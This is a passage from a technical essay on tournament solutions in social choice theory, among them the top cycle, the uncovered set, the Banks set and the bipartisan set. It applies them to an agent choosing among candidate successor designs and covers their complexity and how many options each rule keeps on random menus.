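None of this makes it easier to accept A-minus, which is just A with added waste, when A is available. Brandt and colleagues mention the corresponding defect in elections, where the top cycle can include a candidate even when every voter prefers the same other candidate.

As Brandt and Dong describe it, the top cycle is equivalent to cancelling every preference that lies on a cycle within the menu and then keeping the unbeaten options. All ten preferences among A, B, C, A-minus and B-minus lie on some cycle. This includes the preference for A over A-minus, because A-minus beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. So the rule cancels the agent's preference against waste along with the preferences that really conflict. If the menu holds only A, A-minus and B, there is no cycle and the rule picks A. Adding C makes A-minus acceptable, although C has no bearing on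 whether the waste was worthwhile.

The waste can also be large. Suppose the menu contains A, B and C, together with copies of each that waste one unit, two units, and so on up to a hundred. Suppose also that each preference in the cycle still holds when the preferred successor wastes one unit more than the other, but not when it wastes two more. Then the copy of A that wastes 100 units beats the copy of B that wastes 99, which beats the copy of C that wastes 98, and so on down to a successor that wastes nothing. The top cycle keeps all 303 successors, and so does the Schwartz set, since this menu has no ties. An agent that chose among them at random would waste fifty units on average, although it could have had any of the three outcomes without any waste.

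A defender of Bordes's condition could reply that accepting B commits the agent to accepting A-minus, which it prefers to B. But the case for rejecting A-minus is at least as strong, because A has everything A-minus has and costs less. If Bordes's condition requires the agent to ignore that, this looks like a reason to give it up.

### Removing sure losers first

*Preference Structures* (2018), by the economists Nishimura and Ok, offers a principled way to treat the two kinds of defeat differently. It starts from the observation that some comparisons are easy and others are hard. Most people would easily choose a guaranteed $10 over a guaranteed $5, but would struggle to rank two complicated lotteries. Easy comparisons are unlikely to produce cycles, but hard ones may well do so, even though the agent chooses something each time.

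They therefore describe an agent by two relations. One is a "sure" ranking, written $\succsim$, which covers only the comparisons about which the agent has no doubt. The other, $R$, records what the agent takes from every pair, whether the comparison was easy or hard. Together they form what Nishimura and Ok call a preference structure if they meet these conditions:

- The sure ranking is transitive, but it may leave many pairs unranked.
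- $R$ ranks every pair and may contain cycles.
- $R$ respects the sure ranking. If x is surely better than y, the agent always takes x from the pair, and if the two are surely equal, it is willing to take either.
- $R$ is transitive in combination with the sure ranking. If the agent takes x over y, and y is surely at least as good as z, then it takes x over z. The same holds if x is surely at least as good as y and the agent takes y over z.

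If A is surely better than A-minus, the last condition implies the example's assumption that C beats A-minus as well as A. The agent may have doubts about preferring C to A, but adding waste to A could only strengthen the case for C.

The rule that Nishimura and Ok propose has two steps. The agent removes from the menu every option that is surely worse than some other option on it, and then takes the top cycle of what remains. If $S$ is the menu, the choice set is

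$$\text{TopCycle}\big(\text{Max}(S,\succsim),\,R\big),$$

where $\text{Max}(S,\succsim)$ contains the options in $S$ that survive the first step.

To apply this to the six successors, we need to know which preferences the agent is sure about. One natural answer is those on which its three criteria agree. Suppose that speed, reliability and cost each rank a wasteful copy directly below its original, and D last. Majority voting among the criteria produces exactly the fifteen preferences of the example. Seven of them are unanimous: A over A-minus, B over B-minus, and each of the other five successors over D. In the remaining eight, one criterion disagrees with the other two. Nishimura and Ok use the same construction as one of their examples, with the unanimous preferences as the sure ranking and the majority preferences as $R$, and it satisfies all their conditions.

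In the first step, the agent drops A-minus because of A, B-minus because of B, and D because of any of the others. This leaves A, B and C, none of which is surely better than another. The top cycle of a three-way cycle is the whole cycle, so the rule accepts all three. On the menu with 303 successors, it accepts only the same three.

This also explains why losing to A should disqualify A-minus when losing to C doesn't disqualify A. A is better than C on speed, so the agent has to overrule one of its criteria to prefer C, whereas A-minus is no better than A on any criterion. A-minus was in the top cycle only because it could take A's place in a chain, so removing it leaves the cycle among A, B and C intact.

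The agent has to remove successors such as A-minus before it calculates the top cycle. Suppose the menu contains A, B, C, A-minus and a successor F that loses to A, B and C but beats A-minus. If the agent calculates the top cycle first, it includes F, because F beats A-minus, which beats B, which beats C, which beats A. Removing A-minus afterwards leaves F among the acceptable successors, although F loses to every other successor that remains. If the agent removes A-minus first, F has no wins left and is excluded. Nishimura and Ok therefore count only chains that run entirely through the surviving options.

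Their rule also helps with noisy measurements. If the agent in the example with scores of 92, 90 and 88 is sure of a difference only when it exceeds three points, the first step removes 88, because 92 is surely better. The tie between 92 and 90 then leaves both acceptable. Other ties are still a problem. If A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C, the conditions don't allow the agent to be sure of either strict preference. If A were surely better than B, for instance, C would have to be at least as good as B because it ties with A, but B beats C. The first step therefore removes nothing, and the rule keeps all three successors even though nothing beats A. Using the Schwartz set in the second step would leave only A. Nishimura and Ok accept that another rule could replace the top cycle, and say that no argument from first principles shows theirs to be the right one.

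The rule also has a more basic limit, because on Nishimura and Ok's account an agent can't be sure of any preference in a three-way cycle. If A were surely better than B, then, since B beats C, A would have to beat C as well, but C beats A. This suits the agent with three criteria, since each of its preferences goes against one of them. But if someone insists that they are certain of all three preferences, the account implies that they are mistaken about what they are sure of. Strong support doesn't count as certainty either. In the cycle of twelve options, each option beats the next on eleven criteria out of twelve, so no preference is unanimous. If the agent is sure only when the criteria are unanimous, the rule keeps all twelve options.

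The rule never singles out one member of such a cycle. Nishimura and Ok prove that if the rule leaves exactly one acceptable option on every finite menu, the agent's pairwise preferences have no cycles or ties. They also describe an agent that settles hard comparisons by following an adviser who has a complete and consistent ranking. Following an adviser would avoid the cycle, but the obvious advisers here are the rankings by speed, reliability and cost, which are the rankings that A, B and C have. Choosing an adviser would therefore be much the same problem as choosing a successor.

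Finally, the rule requires more information than the pairwise preferences contain. Two agents could agree on all fifteen comparisons and still get different results. If one of them is sure of nothing, it removes nothing in the first step and is left with the ordinary top cycle, including the wasteful copies. But the comparisons do limit what an agent can be sure of. It can be sure that x is better than y only if x beats y and everything that beats x also beats y. Tournament theorists call this relation covering.

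## Which successors do the uncovered set and its refinements keep?

The uncovered set keeps A, B and C from the menu of six and drops D and both wasteful copies. Unlike Nishimura and Ok's rule, it needs only the fifteen pairwise preferences. Several stricter rules that choose from within the uncovered set also keep A, B and C here, but they can drop more successors on other menus.

### Covering

Without ties, covering an option, in the sense just defined, amounts to beating it and everything it beats. A covers A-minus because A loses only to C, which also beats A-minus. B covers B-minus because B loses only to A and A-minus, which both also beat B-minus. D beats nothing, so all five other successors cover it. Nothing covers A, B or C. C beats A, for example, but doesn't cover it, because A beats B and C doesn't.

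The uncovered set consists of the options that no other option covers. Brandt and colleagues credit the rule to Peter Fishburn (1977) and Nicholas Miller (1980), who proposed it independently, and trace the idea to a 1959 work on game theory by Donald Gillies.

Covering is transitive even when the agent's preferences are not. Suppose x covers y and y covers z. Then x beats everything y beats, which includes z and everything z beats, so x covers z. Covering therefore can't form a cycle, because an option in the cycle would have to cover, and so beat, itself. An agent that starts outside the uncovered set and keeps moving to an option that covers its current one must eventually reach an uncovered option. So the set is never empty, and for every option it leaves out, some member covers that option.

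Equivalently, an option x is uncovered exactly when it reaches every other option through a chain of at most two wins. Suppose y beats x. If y does not cover x, then x beats some z that y does not beat. Since there are no ties, z beats y, so x reaches y through z. Conversely, if x reaches y through some z, then x beats z but y does not beat z, so y does not cover x.

A-minus needs three wins to reach A, and B-minus needs three to reach B, so both fail the test. They are still in the top cycle, which allows chains of any length. Graph theorists call an option that passes the two-win test a "king". *A King for Almost Everyone* (Ismaili Alaoui, Lachish and Mande, 2026) traces the idea to Landau's work in the 1950s on pecking orders among chickens. The option with the most wins is always a king, because anything that covered it would have at least one more win.

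The rule also handles the harder menus from the discussion of the top cycle. On the menu with 303 successors, the version of A that wastes nothing covers every other version of A, and the same holds for B and C, so only the three versions without waste remain. When the menu contains F, whose only win is over A-minus, A covers both F and A-minus, so the agent can rule out both without first removing either one.

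### Reasons to reject what another option covers

The economist Michele Lombardi studied the uncovered set as a rule for individuals. Lombardi (2007), in *Essays on behavioural economic theory*, starts from evidence, like May's, that people sometimes go by the majority of attributes. The relevant chapter, which became a journal article in 2008, proves that an agent's choices follow the uncovered set of some tournament if and only if they meet five conditions:

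- The agent accepts exactly one option from every pair.
- If an option beats each of the others in pairs, the agent accepts only that option.
- If three options form a cycle, the agent accepts all three.
- If the agent accepts an option from each of several menus, it also accepts that option from the menu that combines them. This is expansion consistency, or gamma.
- If the agent accepts x from a menu of more than three options, then for every other option y on it, the agent also accepts x from some smaller menu that contains y. Lombardi calls this "Weakened Chernoff". It is a much weaker relative of alpha, the condition that anyone who chooses from a cycle has to give up.

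These conditions determine which options the agent can accept from the menu of six. If the agent accepted A-minus, then by the last condition it would also accept A-minus from some smaller menu that contains A. If that menu still had more than three options, the condition would apply again, until at most three were left. But on every menu of two or three options that contains both A and A-minus, C beats all the others if it is present, and A does if C is absent. The agent would accept only the option that beats the others, so it cannot accept A-minus from the full menu. The same argument rules out B-minus and D.

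The other conditions force the agent to accept C from the full menu. It accepts C from the menu of A, B and C and from the menu of A, B-minus and C, because its preferences over each menu are cyclic. It also accepts C over A-minus and over D. These menus together contain all six successors, so expansion consistency requires it to accept C from the full menu. Similar arguments work for A and B.

The top cycle satisfies every condition on the list except the last. It accepts A-minus from the menu of A, A-minus, B and C, although it never accepts A-minus from a smaller menu that contains A. So an agent deciding between the two rules can focus on whether an option that is unacceptable in every smaller menu containing a particular rival can become acceptable in a larger one. It's hard to see how adding both B and C could justify the waste in choosing A-minus when adding either alone could not,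 and this seems a good reason to prefer the uncovered set.

The agent takes A-minus over B when they are the only two options, but accepts B and rejects A-minus on the full menu. Ehlers and Sprumont's axiom forbids this reversal. Lombardi shows that the uncovered set can violate the axiom and interprets this as a form of context dependence. The reversal is sensible in this case because the full menu also contains A and C. A makes the waste in A-minus avoidable, and C keeps A from ruling out B, since the agent prefers B to C and C to A.

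Hervé Moulin had already characterised the uncovered set in 1986 as the smallest choice rule that satisfies expansion consistency, picks a maximal option alone when there is one, and ignores the options' names. A rule that ignores names must accept all three options in a cycle, so the earlier argument for accepting C applies to every uncovered option. Moulin's requirement that the rule be the smallest takes the place of Lombardi's last condition. Lombardi's version has the advantage that an observer could test each condition by watching what an agent chooses from different menus. Its last condition also gives an agent that is still looking for a rule a reason to reject A-minus, whereas Moulin's requirement relies on the assumption that fewer acceptable options are better.

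A third reason applies to an agent that gets its preferences by majority vote among criteria. Brandt and colleagues report a theorem by Brandt and Geist about rules that use only pairwise majorities. Such a rule is guaranteed never to choose an option when there is another that every voter prefers if and only if it always chooses from the uncovered set. If criteria take the place of voters, an agent that has kept only its pairwise preferences must therefore reject every covered option to be sure it doesn't accept a successor that is worse than another on every criterion.

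An agent that still knows its criteria could keep more successors. Suppose the menu contains A, B, C and G, where G is a variant of A that is slightly cheaper but slightly slower and less reliable. A beats G by two criteria to one, and both beat B and lose to C, so A covers G. The uncovered set therefore drops G, while Nishimura and Ok's rule, with unanimous preferences as the sure ranking, keeps it because it is better than A on cost. Dropping G seems right for an agent that weighs the criteria equally, because its preferences already take G's lower cost into account.

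### When the agent is indifferent

Without ties, it makes no difference whether we define covering by what the options lose to or by what they beat. With ties the two definitions come apart, and some authors require both. Brandt, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Majoritarian Assignment Rules*, therefore have to work with three common versions of the uncovered set. Take the earlier example in which A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C:

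| x covers y if x beats y and... | Coverings | Uncovered set |
|---|---|---|
| everything that beats x also beats y | A covers B | A and C |
| x beats everything that y beats | B covers C | A and B |
| both of these hold | none | A, B and C |

None of the versions picks A alone, as the Schwartz set does, although nothing beats A.

Brandt and colleagues describe another approach, in which the agent breaks the ties in every possible way and accepts each option that is uncovered at least once. Here the agent accepts all three, since breaking the tie in favour of C creates a cycle. This approach suits an agent whose ties stand for comparisons it has not yet made better than one that is really indifferent. With the test scores of 92, 90 and 88, where the agent ignores gaps of less than four points, it keeps 88, while all three versions in the table drop it.

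### Applying the rule to its own output

An option can owe its place in the uncovered set to an option that the rule rejects. Brandt and colleagues give a tournament with five options in which this happens. Call them P, Q, R, S and T:

| Successor | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| P | Q, R, T | S |
| Q | R, S | P, T |
| R | S, T | P, Q |
| S | P, T | Q, R |
| T | Q | P, R, S |

P covers T, because T beats only Q and P beats both of them. There are no other coverings, so the uncovered set is P, Q, R and S. Q does not cover R at this stage only because R beats T, which beats Q. Once T is removed, R beats only S, and Q beats both R and S, so Q covers R. Applying the rule again removes R and leaves P, Q and S. These form a cycle, so further applications change nothing.

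The iterated uncovered set is what remains when the uncovered set rule is applied repeatedly to its own output until the set stops shrinking. In Brandt's notation, for a rule $S$ and a tournament $T$, $S^1(T) = S(T)$ and $S^k(T) = S(S^{k-1}(T))$. The iterated rule keeps the options that belong to every $S^k(T)$.

It seems odd to keep R because it beats T when the agent has already rejected T. But Brandt and colleagues warn that iterated rules often violate monotonicity, the requirement that an acceptable option stays acceptable if it wins one more comparison and nothing else changes. Under such a rule, a successor could become unacceptable because the agent came to like it better. The uncovered set itself is monotonic.

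### The Banks set

The refinements below all keep A, B and C from the menu of six because, like the uncovered set, they are composition-consistent. This means that when the members of a group all compare the same way with every successor outside it, the agent can treat the group as a single option, choose among the groups, and then choose within those it has accepted. A and A-minus form such a group, as do B and B-minus. The groups {A, A-minus}, {B, B-minus} and {C} form a cycle that beats D, so the agent accepts all three and takes the better member of each. The top cycle satisfies only a weaker version of this condition.

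The Banks set, which Jeffrey Banks introduced in 1985, is defined using rankings in which each option beats every option below it. If no other option can be added anywhere in such a ranking without creating a cycle, the top option belongs to the Banks set. A belongs because it heads the ranking A, A-minus, B, B-minus, D. C can't be added to this ranking, since it beats A but loses to B. A-minus doesn't belong, because A can be added at the top of any ranking that A-minus heads. The same argument excludes every covered option, so the Banks set always lies within the uncovered set.

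It can be smaller, as Brandt and colleagues show with seven options, renamed here for clarity. X loses to L1, L2 and L3, and beats W1, W2 and W3. Within each group of three, 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1. Each W beats the L with the same number and loses to the other two Ls.

X is uncovered because it reaches L1 through W1, L2 through W2, and L3 through W3. But W1, W2 and W3 form a cycle, so a ranking with X at the top can contain at most two of them. If it contains W1 and W2, then L3 beats everything in it and can go above X. The other cases work the same way. The Banks set therefore drops X and keeps L1, L2 and L3. An agent that cares about consistency might like this reason for rejecting X, because the case for X depends on three preferences that form a cycle.

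Finding one member of the Banks set is easy. Brandt and colleagues describe a procedure by Olivier Hudry in which the agent goes through the options in any order and adds each one to a list if it beats everything already on the list. The last option to be added is in the Banks set.

Hudry's procedure corrects the method of comparing designs two at a time, which ended with A-minus when the agent took them in the order A, C, B, A-minus, B-minus, D. With the same order, A joins the list, and so does C because it beats A. B, A-minus, B-minus and D all lose to A, so they don't join, and the agent settles on C. The order can still determine which acceptable successor the agent gets, but no order leads it to a wasteful copy.

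### The minimal covering set and the bipartisan set

Brandt explains another group of refinements using von Neumann and Morgenstern's idea that an objection to an option should count only if it comes from an option that is itself stable. A set of options is a covering set if, whenever any one outside option is added, some member covers that option within the enlarged set. Bhaskar Dutta proved in 1988 that every tournament has a unique smallest covering set and that it lies within the uncovered set.

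Among the five successors P to T, the minimal covering set is P, Q and S. If R joined these three, Q would cover it, and if T joined them, P would. Iterating the uncovered set gives the same result, but here the agent tests each outsider against the proposed set. T can't prevent Q from covering R in this test, because T isn't a member of the set. Unlike many iterated rules, the minimal covering set is monotonic.

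The bipartisan set comes from a game in which two players each name an option without knowing the other's choice. The player whose option beats the other's gains one point and the other player loses one. If both name the same option, neither scores. In a tournament, this game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same lottery over the options. The bipartisan set consists of the options that have a positive probability in that lottery.

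To write this down, let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if x beats y, −1 if y beats x, and 0 if they are the same option. The lottery $p$ must satisfy

$$\sum_x p(x)\,g(x,y) \geq 0 \quad \text{for every option } y.$$

On the menu of six, the lottery gives A, B and C a probability of 1/3 each. A-minus beats B but loses to A and C, so it would lose to the lottery's pick two times in three. B-minus beats only C, so it does no better, and D always loses. For the five successors, the lottery gives P, Q and S 1/3 each.

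An agent choosing a successor has no opponent, but it can use the lottery for the kind of random choice Levy suggested. If it does, no successor on the menu is more likely to beat the one drawn than to lose to it. The probabilities don't measure how good the options are, though. Brandt and colleagues note that keeping only the most probable options would break monotonicity, which the full bipartisan set satisfies. They also report that the bipartisan set always lies within the minimal covering set.

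### The tournament equilibrium set

Thomas Schwartz proposed another refinement in 1990, based on the idea that a defeat should matter less if the winner is itself weak. B loses to both A and A-minus, but since A beats A-minus, only A is a serious challenger to B. Dickey and Terzoglou (2026), in *The Tournament Equilibrium Set Is PSPACE-Complete, Even under Hereditary Uniqueness*, set out the definition in three steps:

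1. To find the serious challengers to an option, take all the options that beat it and apply the tournament equilibrium set to them.
2. Call a non-empty set retentive if it contains the serious challengers to each of its members.
3. Accept every option that belongs to a retentive set with no smaller retentive set inside it.

The definition is recursive but not circular, because the options that beat y never include y, so each step deals with a smaller menu. In the example, C is the only successor that beats A. The serious challenger to B is A, and the serious challenger to C is B, since B beats B-minus. So {A, B, C} is retentive and contains no smaller retentive set. A set containing A-minus would also need C, and therefore B and A, so the copies are excluded.

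Schwartz conjectured that every tournament has only one smallest retentive set. Later work showed that the conjecture was equivalent to the rule's being monotonic and to its having several other attractive properties. A 2013 proof refuted the conjecture by showing that a counterexample with about $10^{136}$ options exists, without constructing one. *A tournament of order 24 with two disjoint TEQ-retentive sets* (Brandt and Seedig, 2013) gave an explicit counterexample with 24 options. The conjecture holds for every tournament with at most 14 options, so an agent with that few successors to choose from can ignore the problem.

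A simpler relative of this rule may be enough. In *Minimal Retentive Sets in Tournaments*, Brandt, Brill and colleagues consider other rules for picking the serious challengers. If every option that beats y counts as a serious challenger to y, the smallest retentive set is the top cycle. Using the top cycle to pick the serious challengers then gives a stricter rule, and repeating the process eventually leads to the tournament equilibrium set. On the menu of six, the first of these stricter rules already accepts only A, B and C. The top cycle keeps A-minus when the agent applies it to the whole menu, but removes it when the agent applies it only to the successors that beat B.

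### Computing the sets

Once the agent knows all its pairwise preferences, it can find the uncovered set by multiplying matrices. Let $M$ have a 1 in row x and column y if x beats y, and a 0 otherwise. The entry of $M^2$ in row x and column y is the number of ways to get from x to y in exactly two wins. A successor x is uncovered exactly when its row in $M^2 + M + I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, contains no zero. The row for A-minus has a zero in the column for A, so A-minus is covered.

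The known methods for some of the refinements are far slower. In the table, "polynomial" means that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of options. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial method for it would give one for every problem in the class NP. Most computer scientists think that some problems in NP have no polynomial method. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as everything in NP and probably harder.

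| Rule | Kept from P to T | Kept from the menu with X | Finding the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered set | P, Q, R, S | L1, L2, L3, X | polynomial |
| Iterated uncovered set | P, Q, S | L1, L2, L3 | polynomial |
| Banks set | P, Q, R, S | L1, L2, L3 | NP-hard |
| Minimal covering set | P, Q, S | L1, L2, L3 | polynomial |
| Bipartisan set | P, Q, S | L1, L2, L3 | polynomial |
| Tournament equilibrium set | P, Q, S | L1, L2, L3 | PSPACE-hard |

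The Banks set is hard to compute because the number of rankings the agent might have to check can grow exponentially. Dickey and Terzoglou prove that deciding whether a given option belongs to the tournament equilibrium set is PSPACE-complete. Their hard cases all have a single smallest retentive set, even after one removes any of the options, so the difficulty does not come from the failure of Schwartz's conjecture. They also prove that if some option on the menu loses to at most four others, the agent can find one member of the tournament equilibrium set in time proportional to the square of the number of options.

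This matters little for a menu of six, where a person can find all these sets by hand, but it would matter for an agent that generates thousands of candidate successors. Such an agent could still use the minimal covering set or the bipartisan set, or find a single member of the Banks set with Hudry's procedure.

### How many comparisons the agent needs

The agent may have to build and test two successors to learn which it prefers, so the number of comparisons matters. Dey (2018), in *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions*, proves that the number of comparisons needed to find the whole uncovered set can grow as the square of the number of options.

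The proof uses a menu on which one successor, x, loses to 500 others (the winners) and beats the remaining 500 (the losers). A successor covers x only if it is a winner and beats all 500 losers. Suppose each winner beats every loser the agent compares it with, except the last of the 500, to which it loses. Any untested pair could then decide whether x is covered, so the agent has to make all 250,000 comparisons between the two groups, about half of all the pairs on the menu. Dey proves bounds of the same order for the top cycle, the Banks set and the bipartisan set.

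The agent needs far fewer comparisons if it knows in advance that the top cycle is small. This won't help much on menus full of wasteful copies, since the copies can make the top cycle very large.

An agent that needs only one successor can make far fewer comparisons. It can first look for a maximal option, which takes at most $2n - \lfloor \log_2 n \rfloor - 2$ comparisons among $n$ options, or 1,989 for a thousand successors. If there is none, it can look for a single uncovered option. Ismaili Alaoui and colleagues report that the best known method without randomness needs on the order of $n^{3/2}$ comparisons, and that any such method needs at least on the order of $n^{4/3}$. For a thousand successors, these are roughly 32,000 and 10,000 comparisons, ignoring constant factors, out of 499,500 pairs. If the agent may choose some comparisons at random, a number proportional to $n$ is enough.

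The successor with the most wins is also uncovered, but finding it takes more comparisons. *Quantum Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (Arora and Kumar, 2026) lists the number as proportional to $n^2$, the same as for finding the whole uncovered set. These savings also depend on the absence of ties. *Hardness of Finding Kings and Strong Kings* (Ismaili Alaoui and Mande, 2025) shows that when some pairs have no winner, there may be no option that reaches all the others in two wins, and that finding out whether one exists can again take on the order of $n^2$ comparisons.

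## How many successors does each rule leave standing?

If one successor beats all the others, the top cycle, the uncovered set and its refinements keep only that one. If none does and the agent's preferences have no ties, the top cycle and the uncovered set each keep at least three. How many more they keep depends on where the agent's preferences come from and on how many near-identical designs are on the menu.

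Without ties, neither rule can keep exactly two options. Suppose the top cycle consisted of x and y, and x beat y. Both beat everything outside the set, so x would beat every other option, and the top cycle would be x alone. Now suppose the uncovered set consisted of x and y, and x beat y. Since x doesn't cover y, there must be some z that y beats and that beats x. The rule rejects z, so either x or y must cover it. But x can't cover z because it loses to z, and y can't because z beats x and y doesn't. With ties, two options can survive, as the scores of 92 and 90 did under the Schwartz set.

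### When every comparison is a coin toss

The simplest way to estimate the size of these sets is to assume that each comparison is an independent coin toss. Let $P(n)$ be the chance that the top cycle keeps all $n$ options. A particular group of $k$ options is the top cycle if its members all reach one another, which has probability $P(k)$, and if each of them beats each of the other $n-k$ options, which has probability $2^{-k(n-k)}$. Exactly one group on any menu is the top cycle, so these probabilities add up to 1 over all groups. Therefore

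$$P(n) = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \binom{n}{k} P(k)\, 2^{-k(n-k)}.$$

Starting from $P(1)=1$, this gives $P(2)=0$, $P(3)=1/4$, and so on. The chance that one option beats all the others is $n/2^{n-1}$.

| Options | One option beats all others | Top cycle keeps everything | Something in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 4 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 31.3% | 53.1% | 15.6% |
| 6 | 18.8% | 68.1% | 13.1% |
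| 7 | 10.9% | 80.0% | 9.1% |

With ten options, the top cycle includes every option about 96% of the time. The menu of six successors is slightly unusual because its top cycle has five members, which happens on only 10% of random menus of that size. Saile and Suksompong (2019), in *Robust bounds on choosing from large tournaments*, credit Moon and Moser with the general result that the chance that the top cycle excludes any option shrinks exponentially as the menu grows.

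The uncovered set does better on small menus but suffers the same fate on large ones. Take any pair in which x beats y. For x to cover y, no third option may both lose to y and beat x. Each third option passes this test with probability 3/4, so the expected number of covering pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\left(\frac{3}{4}\right)^{n-2}.$$

The expected number of covering pairs is about 4.7 for six options, 4.5 for ten, 1.1 for twenty and 0.14 for thirty. The chance that at least one covering pair exists can't exceed this number, so with thirty options the uncovered set removes an option at most 14% of the time. Saile and Suksompong report earlier proofs that the Banks set and the minimal covering set also keep every option on almost all large random menus.

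The bipartisan set is an exception, since it keeps half the options on average. *Majority Relations and Tournament Solutions* (Seedig, 2015) gives the whole distribution, which Fisher and Reeves found in 1995. On a random menu of $n$ options, the set always has an odd number of members, and it has $k$ members with probability $\binom{n}{k}/2^{n-1}$ for each odd $k$. With six options, it keeps one 19% of the time, three 62% of the time and five 19% of the time.

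When the comparisons are coin tosses, each option is in the bipartisan set exactly half the time. Seedig shows that reversing all of an option's comparisons always moves it into the set if it was outside, and out if it was inside. The original and reversed tournaments are equally likely, so each option is in the set as often as it is out. For example, A-minus gets no probability because it is more likely to lose to a successor drawn by the bipartisan lottery than to beat it. After its comparisons are reversed, it is more likely to win, so the old lottery no longer meets its condition and A-minus must enter the set.

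Seedig also shows that any stable rule must include an option in at least one of the two tournaments. A rule is stable if it chooses a given set from each of two menus exactly when it chooses that set from the two menus combined. Any stable rule therefore keeps at least half the options on average. The top cycle and the minimal covering set are stable too, but they keep far more than this minimum.

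### When upsets are rare

Coin tosses are a poor model of an agent that can usually tell a better successor from a worse one. Saile and Suksompong let the probability differ for every pair, requiring only that the comparisons are independent and that each option in a pair wins with probability at least $p$. As the menu size $n$ grows, the top cycle almost certainly keeps every option if $p$ shrinks more slowly than $1/n$. The uncovered set does too if $p$ is at least $c\sqrt{\log n / n}$, where $c$ is a constant above $\sqrt{2}$ and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

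The second threshold comes from counting chains of two wins. Such a chain links x to y when x beats some third option that beats y, and each third option does this with probability at least $p^2$. With $n-2$ third options, the chance that none of them does is at most about $e^{-np^2}$. There are roughly $n^2$ ordered pairs, so the chance that any pair lacks a chain approaches zero once $np^2$ exceeds $2\log n$.

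Both thresholds are close to the best possible. Suppose the $n$ options have an underlying ranking, and an "upset" occurs when a lower-ranked option beats a higher-ranked one. If every upset has probability at most $0.6\sqrt{\log n/n}$, the uncovered set almost certainly removes at least one option from a large menu. If every upset has probability $c/n$, Łuczak and colleagues showed that the top cycle keeps every option with probability approaching $(1-e^{-c})^2$. This requires the highest-ranked option to lose at least once and the lowest-ranked option to win at least once, each with probability about $1-e^{-c}$.

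The top cycle can therefore keep every successor on a large menu even when an agent's preferences look almost perfectly orderly. If upsets have probability $p$, three options form a cycle with probability $p(1-p)$. When 1% of comparisons are upsets, about 1% of triples are cyclic, so an observer who tested a few dozen triples would probably find no cycles. At this rate, the highest-ranked of ten successors beats all the others 91% of the time. With a hundred successors, it does so only 37% of the time, and the top cycle keeps all hundred about 40% of the time. With a thousand, the top cycle keeps every successor, including the lowest-ranked, more than 99.9% of the time.

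The uncovered set is more selective here. On the menu of a thousand, the lowest-ranked successor beats only about ten others. It can reach the highest-ranked successor in two wins only if one of those ten beats the highest-ranked, and the chance of this is about one in ten. A rough calculation suggests that the uncovered set keeps about half of the thousand, which is still a lot for an agent with such a clear underlying ranking.

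Saile and Suksompong also ran simulations, drawing 10,000 tournaments for each menu size and upset probability. When a coin toss decided each comparison, the uncovered set kept every option on almost all menus of fifty or more, and the top cycle already did so on much smaller menus. With an upset probability of 30%, the uncovered set almost never removed anything once menus reached a hundred options. At $p=1/n$ the top cycle kept everything about 40% of the time, as the formula predicts, while at $p=1/n^2$ it nearly always removed something.

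They then made upsets less likely the further apart two options are in the ranking, which seems more realistic. In the most extreme version, the highest-ranked option always beats the lowest-ranked, but neighbours are still almost evenly matched. Even so, all the rules they tested stopped excluding anything as the menu grew. This result goes beyond their theorems, which assume a minimum chance of an upset in every pair, and suggests that near-ties between neighbours are enough to make the sets large.

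### When the preferences come from rankings

All of this assumes independent comparisons, which an agent that combines several criteria doesn't have. If A ranks above B on speed, and B above C, then A must rank above C. A majority vote across criteria preserves some of this order. When three criteria each rank three successors at random, 12 of the $6^3 = 216$ combinations produce a cycle, or about 5.6%, compared with 25% when a coin toss decides each comparison.

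Seedig tested whether the same effect makes the choice sets smaller. The simulations used 51 voters and menus of five to thirty options, with 100 runs for each case. Voters' rankings were random and independent in some models and tended to resemble one another in others. When each voter's preferences were transitive and the menu had at least ten options, every rule except the top cycle discarded at least 75% of the options on average. The top cycle did little better than a crude rule that accepts a maximal option if there is one and otherwise accepts everything.

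Real data looked even more orderly. When Seedig examined PrefLib, a public library of preference data, it contained 354 tournaments based on majority comparisons, and all but nine had an option that beat all the others. In those nine, the uncovered set never had more than four members, although the largest menu had 242 options.

These results are encouraging, but the averages are probably too low for an agent that needs one of these rules. Many of the simulated menus had a maximal option, and on those menus every rule keeps just one option. An agent needs these rules only when its menu has no maximal option, so its set will tend to be larger than the average. Even when coin tosses decide the preferences, the bipartisan set keeps three out of six options on average, but about 3.5 if we leave out the menus with a maximal option. The nine exceptions in PrefLib are closer to the agent's situation,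 but nine is a small sample, and voters' rankings may conflict in different ways from rankings by speed, reliability and cost.

The right assumption for a self-modifying agent probably depends on how it compares successors. If it ranks them all on a few criteria and takes a majority, Seedig's simulations are the better guide. If it runs a fresh noisy test for each pair, the errors are closer to independent and the earlier results apply. In that case, the top cycle may not eliminate any successors for an agent with a thousand candidates.

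The choice among the stricter rules matters less. Seedig checked every possible pattern of wins and losses on menus of up to ten options, about ten million tournaments in all, to find the smallest menus on which any two rules disagree. The top cycle and the uncovered set first differ with four options. The uncovered set and the minimal covering set first differ with five, the bipartisan set and the minimal covering set with six, and the uncovered set and the Banks set with seven. In the simulations, all the rules except the top cycle behaved similarly enough that Seedig recommends choosing among them by their other properties.

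If every successor has the same number of wins, the top cycle, the uncovered set, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set all keep the whole menu. Of the rules described so far, only the Banks set and the tournament equilibrium set can exclude any successors from such a menu.

### How firmly does an option belong?

If a rule leaves an agent with too many successors, the agent can keep only those with the largest margin of victory. *Margin of Victory in Tournaments* (Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong, 2020) defines an accepted option's margin as the smallest number of comparisons that one would have to reverse for the rule to reject it.

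The tests covered menus of up to thirty options, using six random models. For the uncovered set, about two options had the largest margin when the comparisons were coin tosses or noisy versions of a fixed ranking, and about 1.4 did when the voters had transitive rankings. The number stayed roughly constant as the menu grew, although the uncovered set itself can grow. For the top cycle, a single option had the largest margin in about 73% of cases, but in the rest, many options typically shared it.

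This would be a convenient way to narrow the set, especially for an agent that doubts some of its comparisons, because a few errors wouldn't change a verdict with a large margin. But it doesn't narrow the set on the menu of six, where A, B and C all have a margin of one under the uncovered set. If the agent reversed its preference for A over A-minus, A-minus would cover A. If it reversed its preference for B over C, A would cover B. If it reversed its preference for C over A, A would beat everything and so cover C.

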